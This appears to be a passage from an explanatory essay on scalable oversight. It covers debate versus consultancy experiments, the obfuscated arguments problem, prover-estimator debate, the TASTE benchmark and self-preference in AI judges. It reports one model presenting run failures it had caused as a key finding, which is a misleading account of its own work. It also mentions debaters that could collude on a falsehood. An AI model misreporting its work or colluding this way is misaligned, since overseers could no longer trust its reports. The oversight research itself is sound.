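Some of the assumptions concern the judge. A judge who already believes a falsehood may reject every argument against it. The last step of a debate may use terms the judge doesn't know, as when the subject is a proof in unfamiliar mathematics, and the judge then has to check the logic without understanding them. The judge also has to accept that one refuted point can defeat a case, even if the other points were more moving. That rule works well for a chain of deductions but badly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how confident they are in each piece.

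Debate also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It further assumes that they play close to perfectly, which training may not achieve. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to a model that has gone back to lying.

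One proposed test of whether a debate has converged is to ask the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the last statement still changes which side the judge favors, the debate ended before it converged.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know and a judge who knows less than the debaters. In the early experiments, the debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not, and the judge had to answer a question about it based on their arguments. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions.

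*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge without an opponent (Michael et al., 2023; Khan et al., 2024; Kenton et al., 2024). Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

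Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, with weak models judging strong ones. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). This is probably because a quotation from a hidden passage gives the judge a missing fact, while a judge of a maths problem usually has all the facts already but lacks the ability to follow them.

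The comparison with consultancy also exaggerates the benefit of debate. A judge who always trusts the consultant is right 50% of the time if the experimenter assigns the wrong answer in half the cases. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a similar objection, so it also compares debate with a judge who sees only the answer. Its tasks have verifiable answers, and the results favour debate.

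The results from newer models depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 with models as judges, using claims about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved the people's judgments. Among the models, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%. The *p*-values were .044 and .068, so both changes are close to what chance could produce. If debate had no effect in any of 40 experiments, about two would still give a *p*-value below .05.

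A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge checked the result. This performed 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to verify a consensus than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. That is plausible, but a consensus is less reliable when the models are less willing to disagree. Irving and colleagues kept debate zero-sum because debaters who both gain from seeming honest could agree on the same falsehood.

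### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half was false. In some arguments, nobody knows which half is false. This is called the **obfuscated arguments problem**.

Suppose Alice says that 221 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 5, none from 6 to 10 and none from 11 to 14. (If 221 has divisors, one of them must be below its square root, about 14.9.) Bob points to the last range, because 13 × 17 = 221. Now suppose the number is the product of two 600-digit primes, and Alice divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges. Exactly one of her claims is false. Bob can quickly show that the number is not prime with tests that don't find a divisor, but he may have no practical way to find the divisor itself. If he has to guess which claim is false, he will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

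Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater read the other's internal calculations, which would expose a deliberate lie, but Alice's calculations wouldn't reveal the false claim here. Bob could still win in this example by showing the judge the quick test, but there may be no similar shortcut for checking a long argument that a large program is safe.

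In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to say which one is false. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

In the example, the estimator would give each range a probability of 99.9%. Because 999 of the claims are true and one is false, these estimates are right on average, and a prover that cannot find the false claim cannot do better. The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover.

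The estimates still leave Alice's conclusion in doubt. If every probability rose from 99.9% to 100%, all the ranges would be empty and the number would be prime. The protocol therefore rejects her argument for failing the paper's stability condition, which requires that small changes to the subclaims' probabilities not greatly affect the truth of the main claim. By contrast, a claim that most of 1,000 patients recovered, with one subclaim for each patient, would be stable if about 800 had, because adding a tenth of a percentage point to every estimate changes the expected number of recoveries by one.

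An honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a stable argument made of solvable subclaims. If the 600-digit number really had been prime, Alice's argument by ranges would have been correct, but the protocol would still have rejected it. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it could be common, because long arguments often need every step to hold.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

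All of these protocols end at a statement the judge can check. A research proposal may contain no such statement, since nobody knows yet whether the work will be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least predict which proposals experts prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

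Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, gave scores that agreed with these labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about 40% of the time. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

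Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, well below chance. Both proposals in those 18 pairs answered the same question, and the models tended to choose the more direct answer, despite instructions not to focus on directness. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. So part of the gap comes from applying the wrong standard, which developers may be able to correct. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

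Models with strong general ability did not reliably do well on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

The labels are researchers' opinions, so agreement with them doesn't measure how well a model picks research that will succeed. Before any filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Even a model that scored 100% would have learned only what ten people preferred in the cases they felt sure about.

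### Models judging their own work

A model that judges research will often be judging its own work or that of a closely related model. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch's tasks met the standard for employees.

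Models also tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges, and greater ability may not reduce this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the bias persists after researchers allow for real differences in quality, but its cause is unclear. Models may favour text that is familiar, or a style that they consider good and therefore also write in. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may also be unsure, and would have chosen another model's wrong answer as readily. To distinguish this uncertainty from self-preference, researchers need to test the judge on both its own wrong answers and those of other models.

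An obvious remedy is to add judges, and Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among people. A vote among models gains little when they share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. Discussion could help if it brings out errors that some judges had missed, and *TASTE* offers some evidence from people. Among researchers who were strongly confident, agreement with outside colleagues rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% after. Across all levels of confidence, it fell from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues found that the discussions cleared up simple misreadings and exposed real differences of opinion, but only the confident verdicts reached after them were better than chance.

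Models do much better at research when they can test their ideas and see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model received a fixed research problem, designed experiments, read the results and designed more, while a separate agent wrote the code. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing its experiments needed to reach the same score. Because the problem was fixed, the model never had to decide which problem was worth studying, which is the judgement that *TASTE* requires. The results could also show when an experiment was poorly designed.
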